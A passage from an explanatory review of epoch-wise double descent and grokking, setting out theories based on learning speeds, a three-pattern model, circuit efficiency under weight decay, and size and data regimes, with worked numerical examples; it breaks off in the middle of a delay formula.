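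The bump also disappears if the two groups reach their minima together. Heckel and Yilmaz derive the step size for each weight that achieves this. In the example, the slow group needs steps about 220 times larger. Both curves then reach their lowest point at time 1.1, where the total is 0.42. With equal step sizes, the lowest total is 0.59. In this model, the second descent is therefore a sign of inefficient training, because no stopping time suits both groups when they share one step size.

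None of this requires an overparameterised model, which separates the effect from double descent over model size.

### A student that learns from a teacher

Pezeshki and colleagues reach a similar result by a route that does not need examples to far outnumber weights. A fixed linear model, the teacher, produces the labels. A second linear model, the student, trains on them, but receives a distorted version of the teacher's input in which some directions are stretched and others shrunk. The researchers borrow a technique from statistical physics, the replica method, to describe a typical student in very high dimensions with only two numbers. R measures how well the student's outputs align with the teacher's, and Q is the average square of the student's outputs. If the teacher's outputs have an average square of 1, then

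test error = ½ × (1 + Q − 2R)

An untrained student has R = Q = 0 and an error of 0.5, and a perfect one has R = Q = 1 and an error of 0. Overfitting raises Q without raising R enough to compensate. For example, a student with R = Q = 0.5 has an error of 0.25, and if Q grows to 0.8 while R stays at 0.5, the error rises to 0.4.

Plotting R and Q against each other shows the student's path through training. When the stretched directions are 100,000 times as strong as the shrunken ones, the student practically never learns the shrunken ones. Its path passes a point of low error, moves to one with larger outputs and higher error, and stays there. With a smaller ratio, the path comes close to the same high-error point and then turns towards lower error, which is the second descent. The paper describes a ratio of 100 as a 100-fold difference in learning speed, but its formulas multiply time by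 the square of the stretch, as in the derivation above, so the difference is 10,000-fold.

The main formulas assume noise-free labels, so the noise that the student overfits must come from the slow features. While the slow weights are still near zero, the part of each label that depends on the slow features can't be predicted from the fast ones. This part acts as label noise for the fast weights, which fit some of it by chance when the number of examples is limited. As the slow weights grow, the unexplained part shrinks and the fast weights can recover, whereas in the worked example the fast group's noise was permanent. A linear model can therefore show a second descent with or without wrong labels, although in the image experiment of *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the label noise.

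To compare the theory with a real network, Pezeshki and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels wrong, for 1,000 epochs, with many strengths of weight decay and 50 random seeds. With little weight decay, test error fell, rose and fell again. With an intermediate amount it only fell and then rose, and with a large amount the network did not overfit. The student behaves in the same way, and its formulas show why. Weight decay of strength λ and training time t enter them only through the sum

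λ + 1/(ηt)

so weight decay has much the same effect as a limit on training time. An intermediate amount leaves enough time to overfit the fast features and too little to learn the slow ones, which also need larger weights. Weight decay therefore prevents the late improvement here, whereas in the weight-decay explanation of grokking it causes it.

The two results match only in shape. The error measures differ (wrong labels for ResNet18, squared error for the student), and the experiment did not identify which features of the photographs were fast or slow. Pezeshki and colleagues list the linear model's simplicity as a limitation. They also suggest that grokking could be the extreme case, in which the fast features bring training loss so close to zero that the slow ones take very long to learn. *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data* (2026) still cites their model as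 the theoretical explanation of epoch-wise double descent.

### Removing the second descent from networks

If different speeds cause the bump, changing the speeds should remove it. Heckel and Yilmaz tested this on a five-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels. They calculated that the weight changes with the most effect on the untrained network's outputs were mostly in the last layer, so that layer should learn fastest. When they gave the last layer a smaller learning rate than the others, the second descent disappeared and the lowest test error improved. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) counts layer-by-layer learning rates among the useful methods from research on double descent.

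The same approach worked in ResNet18, where the last layer and the last two blocks of layers learned fastest. The researchers cut the step size of these layers from 0.1 to 0.0001 after a few epochs. A cut that large nearly freezes the layers, so it might remove the bump in test error by keeping them from fitting the wrong labels, whether or not it makes the layers learn at the same speed. The five-layer result is therefore cleaner evidence that differences in learning speed cause the bump.

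Heckel and Yilmaz also proved an upper limit on the test error of a very wide two-layer ReLU network. The limit is again a sum of falling and rising terms, with one pair for each training example. An upper limit can have a bump when the error has none, so they also trained such networks. Test error fell twice when the labels had no noise and both layers used the same step size. Making the second layer's step size 80 times smaller removed the bump and lowered the error.

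In principle, three groups of features learned at well-separated speeds should produce three descents. Heckel and Yilmaz could produce more than two descents in the small network, but only within a narrow range of noise levels, and they never saw more than two in standard networks trained on CIFAR-10. If real images contain features that are learned at many different speeds, the theory needs an explanation for why these features so often behave like two groups.

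Stephenson and Lee removed features instead of changing step sizes. They started from a linear model in which all directions would have the same variance given enough data, but some vary less in the training set by chance. A model that learns from those weak directions amplifies any noise in them, so test error can fall late in training only if those directions are fairly free of noise. Stephenson and Lee assumed this, adding noise only to the stronger directions. In Heckel and Yilmaz's model, the slow directions are also weak in the test data, so equal noise in all directions can still produce a bump in test error. Stephenson and Lee acknowledge that it is an open question which kind of noise best represents wrong labels in a deep network.

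Their linear model predicts that a bump in test error appears only above a minimum amount of noise, and that above a second, higher level it is better to stop training at the first minimum. ResNet18 matched this prediction. The second minimum was higher than the first with 10% wrong labels, but lower with between 2.5% and 5% at the network's standard width. The model also predicts that the bump disappears in very large networks. They did not see this, but the networks they were able to train may have been too small.

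They identified the slow features using principal components, which are patterns of pixels ranked by how much the images vary along them. They kept only the largest components in noisily labelled training images and left the test images unchanged. The fewer components they kept, the smaller the bump became. It disappeared when they kept the 100 largest, which contain 90% of the variance, even though ResNet18 could still fit the training set. Test error also rose, as expected if the deleted components were slow to learn but informative. This inference is weakened because a component with low variance is slow for a linear model to learn but not necessarily for ResNet18, and because some of the extra error may have come from testing on images with detail that the training images lacked.

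A second method removed the bump without reducing accuracy. At each point in training, Stephenson and Lee kept the lower layers as they were and replaced the last layer's weights with an approximation of the values that endless training would give them. With this method, test error did not fall twice at any label noise level from 0% to 40%, and it was lower than with standard training whenever there was label noise.

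This result counts against a rival account by Nakkiran and colleagues. They proposed that longer training increases the number of examples a training procedure can fit, and that test error peaks when this number passes the size of the training set. The replacement procedure passes that point without a peak. The account also does not explain why there is a minimum noise level. Heckel and Yilmaz also measured bias in their five-layer network and found that it rose during part of training. It should have fallen if training longer were like using a larger model.

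Heckel and Yilmaz removed the bump by slowing the last layer down, while Stephenson and Lee removed it by moving that layer straight to its end point. Both interventions can work if the bump is a matter of timing, but they suggest different accounts of which layers learn slowly. According to Heckel and Yilmaz, the last layer learns faster than the layers below it. Stephenson and Lee's result suggests that the lower layers have useful features early, but that the last layer takes a long time to use them well. *Two Speeds of Learning* gives some support to the second account, since a linear probe trained on the lower layers' output predicted the true labels better than the network did. But the paper also found that the lower-layer features got worse while test accuracy was falling, so the last layer cannot be the whole cause.

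### Speed in networks with two layers

In linear regression, how fast a direction is learned depends only on the input's variance along it. Olmin and Lindsten (2024), in *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double Descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks*, show that adding a second layer changes this, even if the network stays linear. Along each direction, the network's effective weight is a product, a × b, of one weight from each layer. The slope of the loss with respect to each weight has the other weight as a factor, so if both start close to zero, both slopes are tiny. The product therefore hardly changes at first, then grows quickly, then levels off.

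How soon learning along a direction speeds up depends mainly on how strongly that direction covaries with the label. When the two layers start out balanced, this covariance sets the speed rather than the variance, so the network can learn a faint feature quickly if it is closely tied to the label. Variance dominates again when the layers start out very unequal, as it does in a single layer. In the terms used for shortcuts, both a feature's predictivity and its availability can affect how fast it is learned.

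The initial plateau also makes double descent possible in a second way. In a one-layer model, the slow group's error falls fastest at the start, so the bump in test error can end only when the rise in the fast group's error levels off. In a two-layer model, the slow group's error may stay flat at first, and its later drop can end the bump by itself. In simulations with ten weights, differences in covariance with the label produced double descent only with two layers.

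Olmin and Lindsten keep one part of the earlier account, which is that the error curve of a single direction never falls twice, so double descent must still come from several curves added together. With two directions, it cannot occur if the faster one never overfits. Olmin and Lindsten also derive a necessary condition for double descent. In a one-layer model, the rise in the fast curve must start to level off before the slow curve reaches its minimum. This condition rules out very little, since it can hold even when there is no double descent. If both groups in the worked example learned at the same speed, these times would be 1.8 and 2.4, which meets the condition, but the error curve would have no bump.

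Their analysis depends on starting weights chosen so that the directions never interact, which random weights do not guarantee. When the two groups differed greatly, one curve tended to hide the other, so they had to put nine of the ten weights in one group to make the bump visible. Even a large difference in speed does not produce a visible bump if the slow group is too small or too large a part of the total.

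### Other data, and the wrong labels that remain

Two later experiments found epoch-wise double descent under different conditions. In *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (2025), networks sorted simulated particle collisions into four types. Test loss fell twice when the types appeared in the same unequal proportions as in the full simulation, but not when they were equally common. The researchers suggest that the imbalance changes how fast the network learns individual features. They did not measure those speeds, and the unbalanced set also had 7 million collisions, compared with 800,000 in the balanced set.

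*Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that test loss can also fall twice in networks that learn to generate data by removing noise from it. In the widest networks, test loss reached a minimum after about 10,000 updates, rose, and then fell again. Networks of medium width overfitted without a second fall, and the test loss of small networks fell throughout. The paper describes this pattern as clearly different from double descent in networks that learn from labels, so it is uncertain whether the same explanation applies to both.

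Kubo and colleagues object more directly. Their seven-layer network improved late in training while still reproducing its wrong labels. They think a difference in learning speed cannot explain why a network that has fitted so many wrong labels generalises well.

In a linear model, differences in learning speed can partly explain why fitting noise does little harm, because the worked example ends with a low test error after fitting all its noise. But Heckel and Yilmaz's derivation assumes far more examples than weights, and such a model cannot fit every wrong label. In a network that does fit them, something must keep the memorised labels from affecting its answers to similar new images. Learning speeds could explain when test error starts to rise or fall without explaining why the memorised labels do so little harm.

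Kubo and colleagues looked for an answer in the network's activations, the values its units produce for a given image. For each class, they compared the average activations for correctly labelled training images with those for wrongly labelled ones. As the network fitted the wrong labels, the two averages moved apart, most of all in the later layers. Test images that the network classified correctly produced activations like those of the correctly labelled training images, while the activations for misclassified test images were like those of the wrongly labelled ones. The network seems to process the two kinds of image along partly separate routes. This separation is not enough to cause a second descent, because a five-layer network showed about as much separation, but its test loss never fell a second time.

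They also found a single unit in the second layer whose activation started growing at about the epoch when test loss began its second fall, and grew to more than ten times the typical size. The size of the activation depended on what the image showed, not on its label. They propose that this unit compresses the general patterns into a small part of the network, which leaves the rest free to store wrong labels. The evidence for this is mainly the timing, but the two smaller networks developed similar units just before epoch 1,000,000 without a second fall in test loss.

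## A model with quick, overfitting and slow patterns

A network that still predicts the wrong labels it was trained on, yet classifies new images well, must hold more than one pattern at a time. Davies and colleagues built a small mathematical model on this idea, in which several patterns can fit the same training example and test accuracy depends on which of them the network uses on new inputs. The model describes only how well each pattern works as training goes on, and leaves out the network's weights.

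Davies and colleagues use this model to argue that grokking and epoch-wise double descent both happen because the network first learns quick patterns that generalise poorly, then slower ones that generalise well and that training ultimately favours. They also use it to argue that patterns develop with network size much as they do with training time, so both effects should appear as networks get larger.

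### The equations

Each pattern i has a predictiveness p_i(t), the probability that the pattern, as the network has learned it by step t, classifies a training example correctly. Unlike predictivity, it changes during training, following an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

p_i(t) = γ_i / (1 + exp(−α_i (t − b_i)))

The ceiling γ_i, between 0 and 1, is the highest predictiveness the pattern can reach. The inflection point b_i is the step at which predictiveness is half the ceiling and rising fastest. The learning speed α_i sets how steep the curve is, and going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4/α_i steps. Speed and inflection point are separate parameters, but for a pattern to start at 1% of its ceiling or less, b_i must be at least 4.6/α_i. A pattern with a low α_i that starts near zero must therefore also have a late b_i.

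The network gets a training example right if at least one pattern does. The model treats the patterns' successes as independent, so the chance that they all fail is the product of their separate chances of failing:

training accuracy = 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

For test accuracy, each pattern also has a generalisation parameter g_i, the share of new inputs it gets right among those the network handles with it. The model assumes that patterns which succeed more often in training also handle more of the test inputs. For any set A of patterns, let P_A be the probability that exactly those patterns succeed on a training example, and let G(A) be the average of their generalisation parameters. Then

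test accuracy = Σ P_A × G(A)

where the sum runs over all the sets. In effect, when several patterns fit an example, the network picks one of them at random to handle a similar test input.

Davies and colleagues allow one exception, a preferred pattern k. If A contains k, G(A) equals g_k regardless of which other patterns A contains. This preference represents an inductive bias, a tendency of the training procedure to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

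Double descent and grokking both need three patterns. The heuristic pattern is the quickest to learn and generalises well on the examples it covers. The overfitting pattern comes somewhat later and fits the training data but generalises poorly. The slow-generalising pattern comes last, generalises well and is preferred over the other two.

### One case in numbers

Suppose the heuristic pattern has a predictiveness of 0.1, the overfitting pattern has reached 1, and the slow pattern is at 0.2 and still rising. Their generalisation parameters are 0.9, 0 and 1. The overfitting pattern succeeds on every example, so training accuracy is 1 and there are four possible sets of successful patterns.

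| Patterns that succeed | Share of examples | G without preference | G with preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting only | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| Heuristic and overfitting | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Overfitting and slow | 0.18 | 0.50 | 1 |
| All three | 0.02 | 0.63 | 1 |

Multiplying each share by its G and adding up gives a test accuracy of about 0.24 with the preference and 0.14 without it.

Once the slow pattern reaches 1, test accuracy is 1 with the preference. Without it, the slow pattern shares every test input with the overfitting pattern, and test accuracy stops at about 0.51. Longer training cannot raise it, because every pattern has reached its maximum. Adding more good patterns raises it only slowly. With k perfect patterns alongside the overfitting one, test accuracy is at most k/(k + 1), so a network would need 99 perfect patterns to reach 99%.

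The patterns' speeds determine when training and test accuracy rise. If the overfitting pattern has α = 1 and b = 10, and the slow pattern has α = 0.1 and b = 100, training accuracy passes 99% at about time 15 and test accuracy at about time 145. If the slow pattern is ten times slower, with α = 0.01 and b = 1,000, test accuracy passes 99% at about time 1,455, and the time for training accuracy doesn't change. If the slow pattern has the same speed and inflection point as the overfitting pattern, both accuracies pass 99% at almost the same time.

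The different learning speeds produce the delay in generalisation. The slow pattern prevails in the end because of the preference for it, which Davies and colleagues assume. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) propose a possible reason for this preference in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, which is that weight decay favours the general rule because the rule needs smaller weights.

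### From double descent to grokking

Changing only the ceilings of the heuristic and slow patterns switches the model between double descent and grokking. For double descent, the heuristic pattern must cover much of the data and the slow pattern only part of it, while for grokking the heuristic pattern covers very little and the slow pattern covers everything. The table uses invented ceilings of 0.8, 1 and 0.6 for double descent and 0.1, 1 and 1 for grokking, with the same generalisation parameters as before and the preference in place.

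| The network has learned | Double descent: training accuracy | Double descent: test accuracy | Grokking: training accuracy | Grokking: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The heuristic pattern | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| The overfitting pattern as well | 1.00 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| All three | 1.00 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In both double descent and grokking, test accuracy rises, falls and rises again. In grokking, the early rise is small and easy to miss, and the late rise is so large that it looks like a different phenomenon. Halfway between the two settings, with ceilings of 0.45, 1 and 0.8, test accuracy goes from about 0.4 to 0.2 and then to 0.84, so there is no sharp boundary between double descent and grokking.

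Power and colleagues distinguished grokking from double descent because grokking happens so long after the network has fitted its training data. In the model, that delay is set by the slow pattern's inflection point, which can take any value. One formula can describe both curves, with a smooth path between them, but they may still have different causes in real networks. *Two Speeds of Learning* attributes one case of double descent to unusual training settings rather than to the process it finds in grokking.

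Without a preference for the slow pattern, test accuracy still rises a second time, from 0.36 to 0.51 in the double-descent case and from 0.05 to 0.51 in the grokking case. A late improvement on its own is therefore weak evidence that training favours the slow pattern. The evidence is stronger if the network still fits all its training labels and ends close to perfect on new inputs, as networks do in grokking.

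### The zero rule in division modulo 97

If grokking has the same three stages as double descent, there should be an early peak in test accuracy that nobody had noticed. Davies and colleagues looked for it in division modulo 97, where Power and colleagues had shown grokking. They used a similar two-layer transformer and typically trained it for 400,000 steps. Test accuracy did have a small early peak when plotted on a logarithmic scale. The three stages were much clearer in the test loss, which fell, rose and fell again. The loss curve that Power and colleagues published also shows the last two stages, with test loss rising from about step 100 to about step 100,000 and then falling.

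At the peak, the network got 96 test questions right. The rule that zero divided by anything is zero accounts for about half of them, since the full table has 96 questions with zero on top and about 48 of these fall in the test half. Guessing on the other 4,608 test questions, with a 1 in 97 chance each time, would give about 48 more. The total is about 2% of the test half, twice what guessing alone would give. Davies and colleagues counted the zero questions separately and found that the network was getting every one right at that point.

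Test accuracy then fell, and on the remaining questions it fell below chance. Davies and colleagues think this is probably because training and test answers in a division table are anticorrelated. In the table for division modulo 5, the row for x = 2 contains each of the answers 1, 2, 3 and 4 exactly once. The training cells in that row hold 2 and 4, so the hidden cells must hold 1 and 3. A network that has learned to associate x = 2 with the answers it saw in training will guess 2 or 4 for the hidden cells and be wrong every time. The same applies to each column.

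This is good evidence for a heuristic pattern in grokking, since Davies and colleagues name the pattern and track it. It fits the rest of the model less well. In the equations, test accuracy drops because the overfitting pattern takes half of the inputs that the heuristic pattern used to handle, so the network should start to get questions involving zero wrong. The drop that Davies and colleagues describe comes from the other questions, where the network loses its lucky guesses. The model has no term for lucky guesses, so an example that no pattern fits adds nothing to test accuracy.

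### Grokking as networks get wider

To test the claim about size, Davies and colleagues trained transformers of many widths on the same task and compared their test loss after a fixed number of steps. Width is the number of values the network uses to represent each symbol. When the number of steps was large enough to eventually reach a low loss, test loss first fell as width increased, rose steeply around the width at which the networks could fit the training set, and then fell again. Accuracy showed a similar delay, as networks generalised only at widths well beyond the width needed to fit the training data. Davies and colleagues call this model-wise grokking and describe their result as its first demonstration.

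A more ordinary explanation of model-wise grokking is that larger networks often learn more per step. After the same number of steps, a narrow network may therefore be at an earlier stage of learning than a wide one, and networks ordered by width would show the stages of a single training run in order. This explanation is compatible with the claim that size and time are interchangeable, but if it is right, the patterns are hardly needed to explain model-wise grokking.

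Later experiments suggest that a network's size affects the order in which it learns patterns, as well as the pace. On modular division, Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found that small transformers generalise with no delay, while larger ones memorise first. If size acted only as extra training time, every network would go through the same stages, only sooner or later.

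The effect of network size depends on the amount of data. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, varied both for addition modulo 113. With plenty of data, accuracy on unseen sums rose steadily with network size. With less data, it rose, fell and rose again. They explain the difference by two thresholds. The number of examples a network can memorise rises with its size, while the number it needs before it switches from memorising to the general rule falls, from about 4,000 at width 32 to about 3,000 at width 64. When data are scarce, networks in a middle range of sizes can memorise every example but never learn the general rule.

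Width also had little effect on when a different kind of network generalised. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) reports 356 completed runs on modular addition and division, using plain networks with two hidden layers. Doubling the width brought generalisation forward by a factor of only about 1.2, compared with about 4 for doubling the share of the table used for training and about 1.6 for doubling the weight decay. On those figures, making a network about 13 times wider would help as much as training it for twice as long. The estimate rests on just three widths, though, and the smallest of these networks already had about 100,000 weights. Davies and colleagues saw test loss rise steeply near the size at which a network can first fit its training set, which may be well below that range.

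### How much the model assumes

With three patterns, the model has twelve adjustable numbers (a ceiling, a speed, an inflection point and a generalisation parameter for each pattern), plus the choice of preferred pattern. That many settings let it produce almost any curve that rises, falls and rises again. Davies and colleagues show that the model can produce the right shape, but they did not fit it to a training run. Apart from their count of zero questions, they did not measure how predictive any pattern was, so the curves for the overfitting and slow patterns are hypothetical.

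The sigmoid itself has some support from theory. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) derives such a curve for linear networks with hidden layers. If s is the strength of the correlation between one direction in the input and the output, the network's learned link along that direction is

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1) × exp(−2st/τ))

where u₀ is its small starting value and τ sets the time scale. This is a sigmoid with ceiling s, speed 2s/τ and inflection point (τ/2s) × ln(s/u₀ − 1). All three depend on s, whereas Davies and colleagues set them freely. With u₀ = 0.001, a link with s = 0.1 has a tenth of the ceiling and a tenth of the speed of a link with s = 1, and its inflection point comes nearly seven times as late. Slow links in such a network are therefore weak ones, but grokking requires a slow pattern with the highest possible ceiling. The comparison is loose,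 since u measures the strength of a link and not how often it gives the right label, and a weak link can still settle the answer where no stronger one applies. It does show that a derived sigmoid need not allow the combination that grokking needs.

Researchers can measure patterns one at a time when the task has known parts. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) describes a network that learns many separate parity problems, some more common than others. In the mathematical model, skill at each problem grows along its own sigmoid, later for rarer problems, and these curves describe a real neural network's progress well. The model is built so that the skills don't affect one another, which is easier to justify for unrelated problems than for two ways of solving the same problem.

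One of Davies and colleagues' two independence assumptions is that whether one pattern succeeds on an example doesn't depend on whether another does. This matters when the heuristic and slow patterns both cover much of the data, as in the double-descent case above. Final test accuracy is 0.69 if the slow pattern succeeds only on examples that the heuristic pattern also gets right, and 0.78 if the two overlap as little as possible. Whether longer training improves on the first peak of 0.72 therefore depends on this overlap, which nobody has measured.

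The more serious assumption is that patterns develop independently over time. Each curve depends only on t, so a pattern develops the same way whether or not others have already fitted the data. In gradient descent, patterns share one loss, and a pattern that fits every example removes most of the error that would otherwise drive the others' development. Varma and colleagues simulated two solutions that share a loss under weight decay. When the slow one had no advantage in weight size, it never grew, and test loss stayed high. In the equations of Davies and colleagues, a slow pattern without the preference still rises to its ceiling and takes over half the test inputs.

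Their own explanation of weight decay depends on this kind of interaction. They suggest that weight decay speeds up grokking by holding back memorised solutions, which lets the general one develop sooner. They also cite Liu and colleagues (2022), who made a simple network generalise earlier by giving its input layer a larger learning rate than the later layers. Heckel and Yilmaz had similarly removed double descent by slowing the last layer. The model can represent Liu and colleagues' result by changing the speeds of individual patterns, but in its equations, weakening the overfitting pattern does not speed up the slow one.

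The model also cannot explain why memorised wrong labels do so little harm. If 20% of the training labels are wrong, even a perfect rule matches only 80% of them, so its ceiling is 0.8. Suppose a network has that rule, with the preference, and an overfitting pattern that stores every label. Its test accuracy in the model is 0.8, although the perfect rule would get every correctly labelled test image right. This is because, in the model, memorised mistakes carry over to new images in the same proportion as they occur in training.

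Davies and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty. Their model treats training and test examples differently, but a real network's output depends only on the input and the weights, not on whether the example was in the training set. They offer another picture, in which each pattern covers a region of possible inputs and a test input goes at random to one of the patterns that cover it. A preferred pattern is then one whose region overlaps with no other on the test set. This clarifies what the preference means, but it does not explain how training would remove the other patterns from that region.

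Weight decay can hardly be the reason in their own experiments. They used a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.00001, so decay shrank each weight by one part in a hundred million per step, or about 0.4% over 400,000 steps.

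## The view that weight decay favours the generalising solution

Weight decay can change which solution a network learns only if it is strong enough to shrink the weights noticeably during training. It was strong enough in the experiments of Varma and colleagues, who used a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. Each step shrank every weight by 0.1%, so a weight that received no gradient from the loss would halve in about 700 steps. They also explain when and why a general rule needs smaller weights than stored answers do.

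### Two circuits that share a penalty

A circuit, in this argument, is any mechanism inside the network that turns inputs into scores. Varma and colleagues assume that there are two: a memorising circuit, which stores the training answers, and a generalising circuit, which computes a rule. The size of a circuit's weights is its norm, the square root of the sum of their squares. Training lowers the sum

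total loss = classification loss + (α/2) × norm²

where α sets the strength of weight decay. The classification loss is the average of −log(probability of the right label), and the probabilities come from the scores z through a function called softmax:

probability of label y = exp(z_y) / Σ exp(z_k)

Once the network labels every training example correctly, doubling all its scores changes none of its answers but raises the probability it assigns to the right label. With two labels and scores of 1 and 0, that probability is 0.73, and with scores of 2 and 0 it is 0.88. The classification loss therefore keeps pushing the scores up, which usually takes larger weights. The weight decay penalty pushes the weights down, and training settles where the two balance.

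Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large scores from a small parameter norm. When two circuits fit the training set, strengthening the efficient one and weakening the other can reduce the weight decay penalty without changing the scores. Gradient descent can therefore keep lowering the total loss long after training accuracy has reached 100%.

Efficiency alone would not delay generalisation, so the generalising circuit must also be slower to learn. In a simulation where the memorising circuit needed twice the norm to produce the same scores, the generalising circuit did not grow noticeably until about step 2,500. It then replaced the memorising circuit, and the total norm fell. When Varma and colleagues made the two circuits equally fast to learn, test loss fell with training loss from the start.

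How complete the replacement is depends on how scores grow with weights. In a plain ReLU network with κ layers, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the scores by c^κ. Varma and colleagues prove that if κ is 2 or more, and both circuits give the same scores on the training set, the total loss is lowest when the efficient circuit does all the work. If κ is below 2, both circuits survive, each with a strength proportional to

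1 / P^(2κ/(2 − κ))

where P is the norm the circuit needs for a standard score. The simulation used κ = 1.2, which makes the strength proportional to 1/P³, so the memorising circuit ends up with an eighth of the strength of the other.

### A critical number of examples

A general rule already gives the right answer for a new training example, so the norm of the weights that implement it can stay the same as the training set grows. A memorising circuit has to store each new example, which requires a larger norm. Memorising should therefore need a smaller norm than the rule only up to a certain training set size, which Varma and colleagues call the critical data set size.

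In an invented example, the rule needs a squared norm of 400 to give every correct answer a score of 10, while storing a single answer with the same score needs 0.2.

| Training examples | Squared norm for stored answers | Squared norm for the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 400 |
| 2,000 | 400 | 400 |
| 3,000 | 600 | 400 |

The critical size is 400 / 0.2 = 2,000 examples. Doubling the weight decay doubles the penalty for both circuits, so the critical size stays the same, although the network may reach the solution with the lower penalty sooner. If a network has learned the rule from 3,000 examples and then continues training on only 500 of them, storing the answers incurs a quarter of the rule's penalty. This suggests that the network should go back to memorising, which nobody had reported before.

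### Networks that lose the rule again

Varma and colleagues tested these predictions on one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 possible questions. To measure the weight norm that memorising requires, they trained networks on random labels, which no rule fits. To measure the norm that the rule requires, they used networks trained on so much data that over 95% of the size of their scores came from the known general method for this task. To produce the same score, the memorising networks needed a larger norm as the data set grew, but the generalising networks did not. The norm needed varied a lot between random seeds, and a few memorising networks needed a smaller norm than generalising ones.

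Next, they trained networks on the full table and continued training them on only a small part of it. When that part was above a certain size, test accuracy stayed high. Below that size, test accuracy dropped to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed perfect, an effect they call ungrokking. The networks forgot answers they had been trained on, although nothing in the new training set contradicted those answers. The threshold was sharp and almost the same for every strength of weight decay. Ordinary forgetting could explain some loss of accuracy, but it does not predict either of these findings. Most of nine further tasks gave similar results.

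Near the critical dataset size, the theory allows training to end with either one circuit or a mixture of the two. In 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six ended with partial generalisation, called semi-grokking. In one of these, test accuracy rose late and settled at 83%. Another run stayed near 55% for ten million epochs, then rose to 100% just as the network's norm suddenly dropped. The researchers suggest that the network had found a more efficient version of the rule.

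The amount of data needed also depended on the network's starting weights, which a theory based only on efficiency does not predict. Networks that began with random weights needed about 2,000 examples to reach around 70% test accuracy, whereas networks that had already learned the rule kept that accuracy with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues therefore call the critical size an oversimplified concept. Even so, their theory correctly predicted a new effect before anyone had looked for it, which few explanations of grokking have done.

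### A small subnetwork takes over

If a generalising circuit replaces a memorising one, the change should be visible in individual units. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, looked for this change in networks with 1,000 hidden units, trained with weight decay on 1,000 examples. The label was the product of three of the 40 input values, each +1 or −1. At each stage of training, they removed the units with the smallest incoming weights to find the fewest they could keep without changing the network's answers.

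When test accuracy jumped, that number fell by orders of magnitude, to six units in three runs and eight in the other two. These units had been almost inactive while the network memorised. Their weights began to grow quickly just before the jump, while those of the other units slowly decayed. A standard construction needs eight units, one for each combination of the three values, but Merrill and colleagues worked out by hand that six are enough. Another construction needs only four, but training never produced it.

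These results fit the theory well, although they show only that the growth of a few units coincides with generalisation. Merrill and colleagues think the growth causes it but did not intervene to test this. They also found that, on modular addition, the network's test accuracy before grokking matched the share of test questions whose reversed form (b + a instead of a + b) was in the training set. So before the network learned to add, it was not only storing answers but had also learned that order does not matter.

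### Four regimes of model size and data size

Huang and colleagues extended the theory to networks of different sizes. They divide training runs into four regimes using two thresholds, the number of examples a network can memorise and the number it needs before training favours the rule. The table gives one of their examples of each regime, for addition modulo 113.

| Regime | Width | Training examples | Course of training |
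|---|---|---|---|
| Progression | 8 | 3,000 | The network stores part of the data, then learns some of the rule |
| Memorising only | 32 | 2,600 | The network stores all the data and never generalises |
| Semi-grokking | 32 | 3,000 | The network stores all the data, then partly generalises |
| Grokking | 64 | 3,000 | The network stores all the data, then generalises almost perfectly |

In progression, the network is too small to memorise all the training data, so it can reduce the classification loss further only by learning the rule, and its weight norm rises as it generalises. In grokking, the classification loss is already close to zero, and the weight norm falls as the rule replaces memorisation. A network can therefore generalise late for two different reasons, and weight decay is involved only in grokking.

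The framework predicts that a harder rule will widen the range of sizes at which networks memorise without generalising. Huang and colleagues tested this with (a + b)² modulo 113. With 3,000 examples, accuracy on unseen questions fell to zero at width 24, whereas for plain addition it only dipped.

A second experiment is harder to interpret. When Huang and colleagues mixed addition with subtraction questions with random answers, networks had to be about 1,570 times larger before they generalised well on addition. They argue that storing the random answers had used up the smaller networks' capacity. But doubling the number of random answers from 3,000 to 6,000 made little difference to the size required, which is surprising if capacity is the reason. The theory also does not explain why wider networks need fewer examples to prefer the rule, which Huang and colleagues take from their measurements.

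### How long the weights take to shrink

If shrinking weights cause the model to reach the generalising solution, the time they take to shrink should explain the delay. *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) illustrates this with a model that has only two weights, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, trained on a single sum, 1 + 1 = 2. The weights start at −1 and 1. Because both inputs are 1, training changes both weights by the same amount, and they quickly reach 0 and 2. These values fit the example but give 8 for 3 + 4. Every pair of weights that adds up to 2 fits equally well, and weight decay slowly moves the model along these pairs to the one with the smallest norm, 1 and 1, which adds any two numbers correctly. With weaker weight decay, this takes longer.

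Musat proves a general version for networks trained on squared error, in the limit of very small steps and very weak weight decay. Once such a network fits its data, its weights move in whichever direction reduces their norm fastest while keeping the loss near zero. In small networks trained on modular addition, the updates were closest to this direction while the networks were generalising. The proof does not guarantee that the solution with the smallest norm is the right one. If the true rule in the two-weight example had been 2x₂, weight decay would have moved the model away from the correct solution it started with.

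Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, turn the idea into a formula for the delay:

delay ≈ (1 / rate) × ln(V_mem / V_post)

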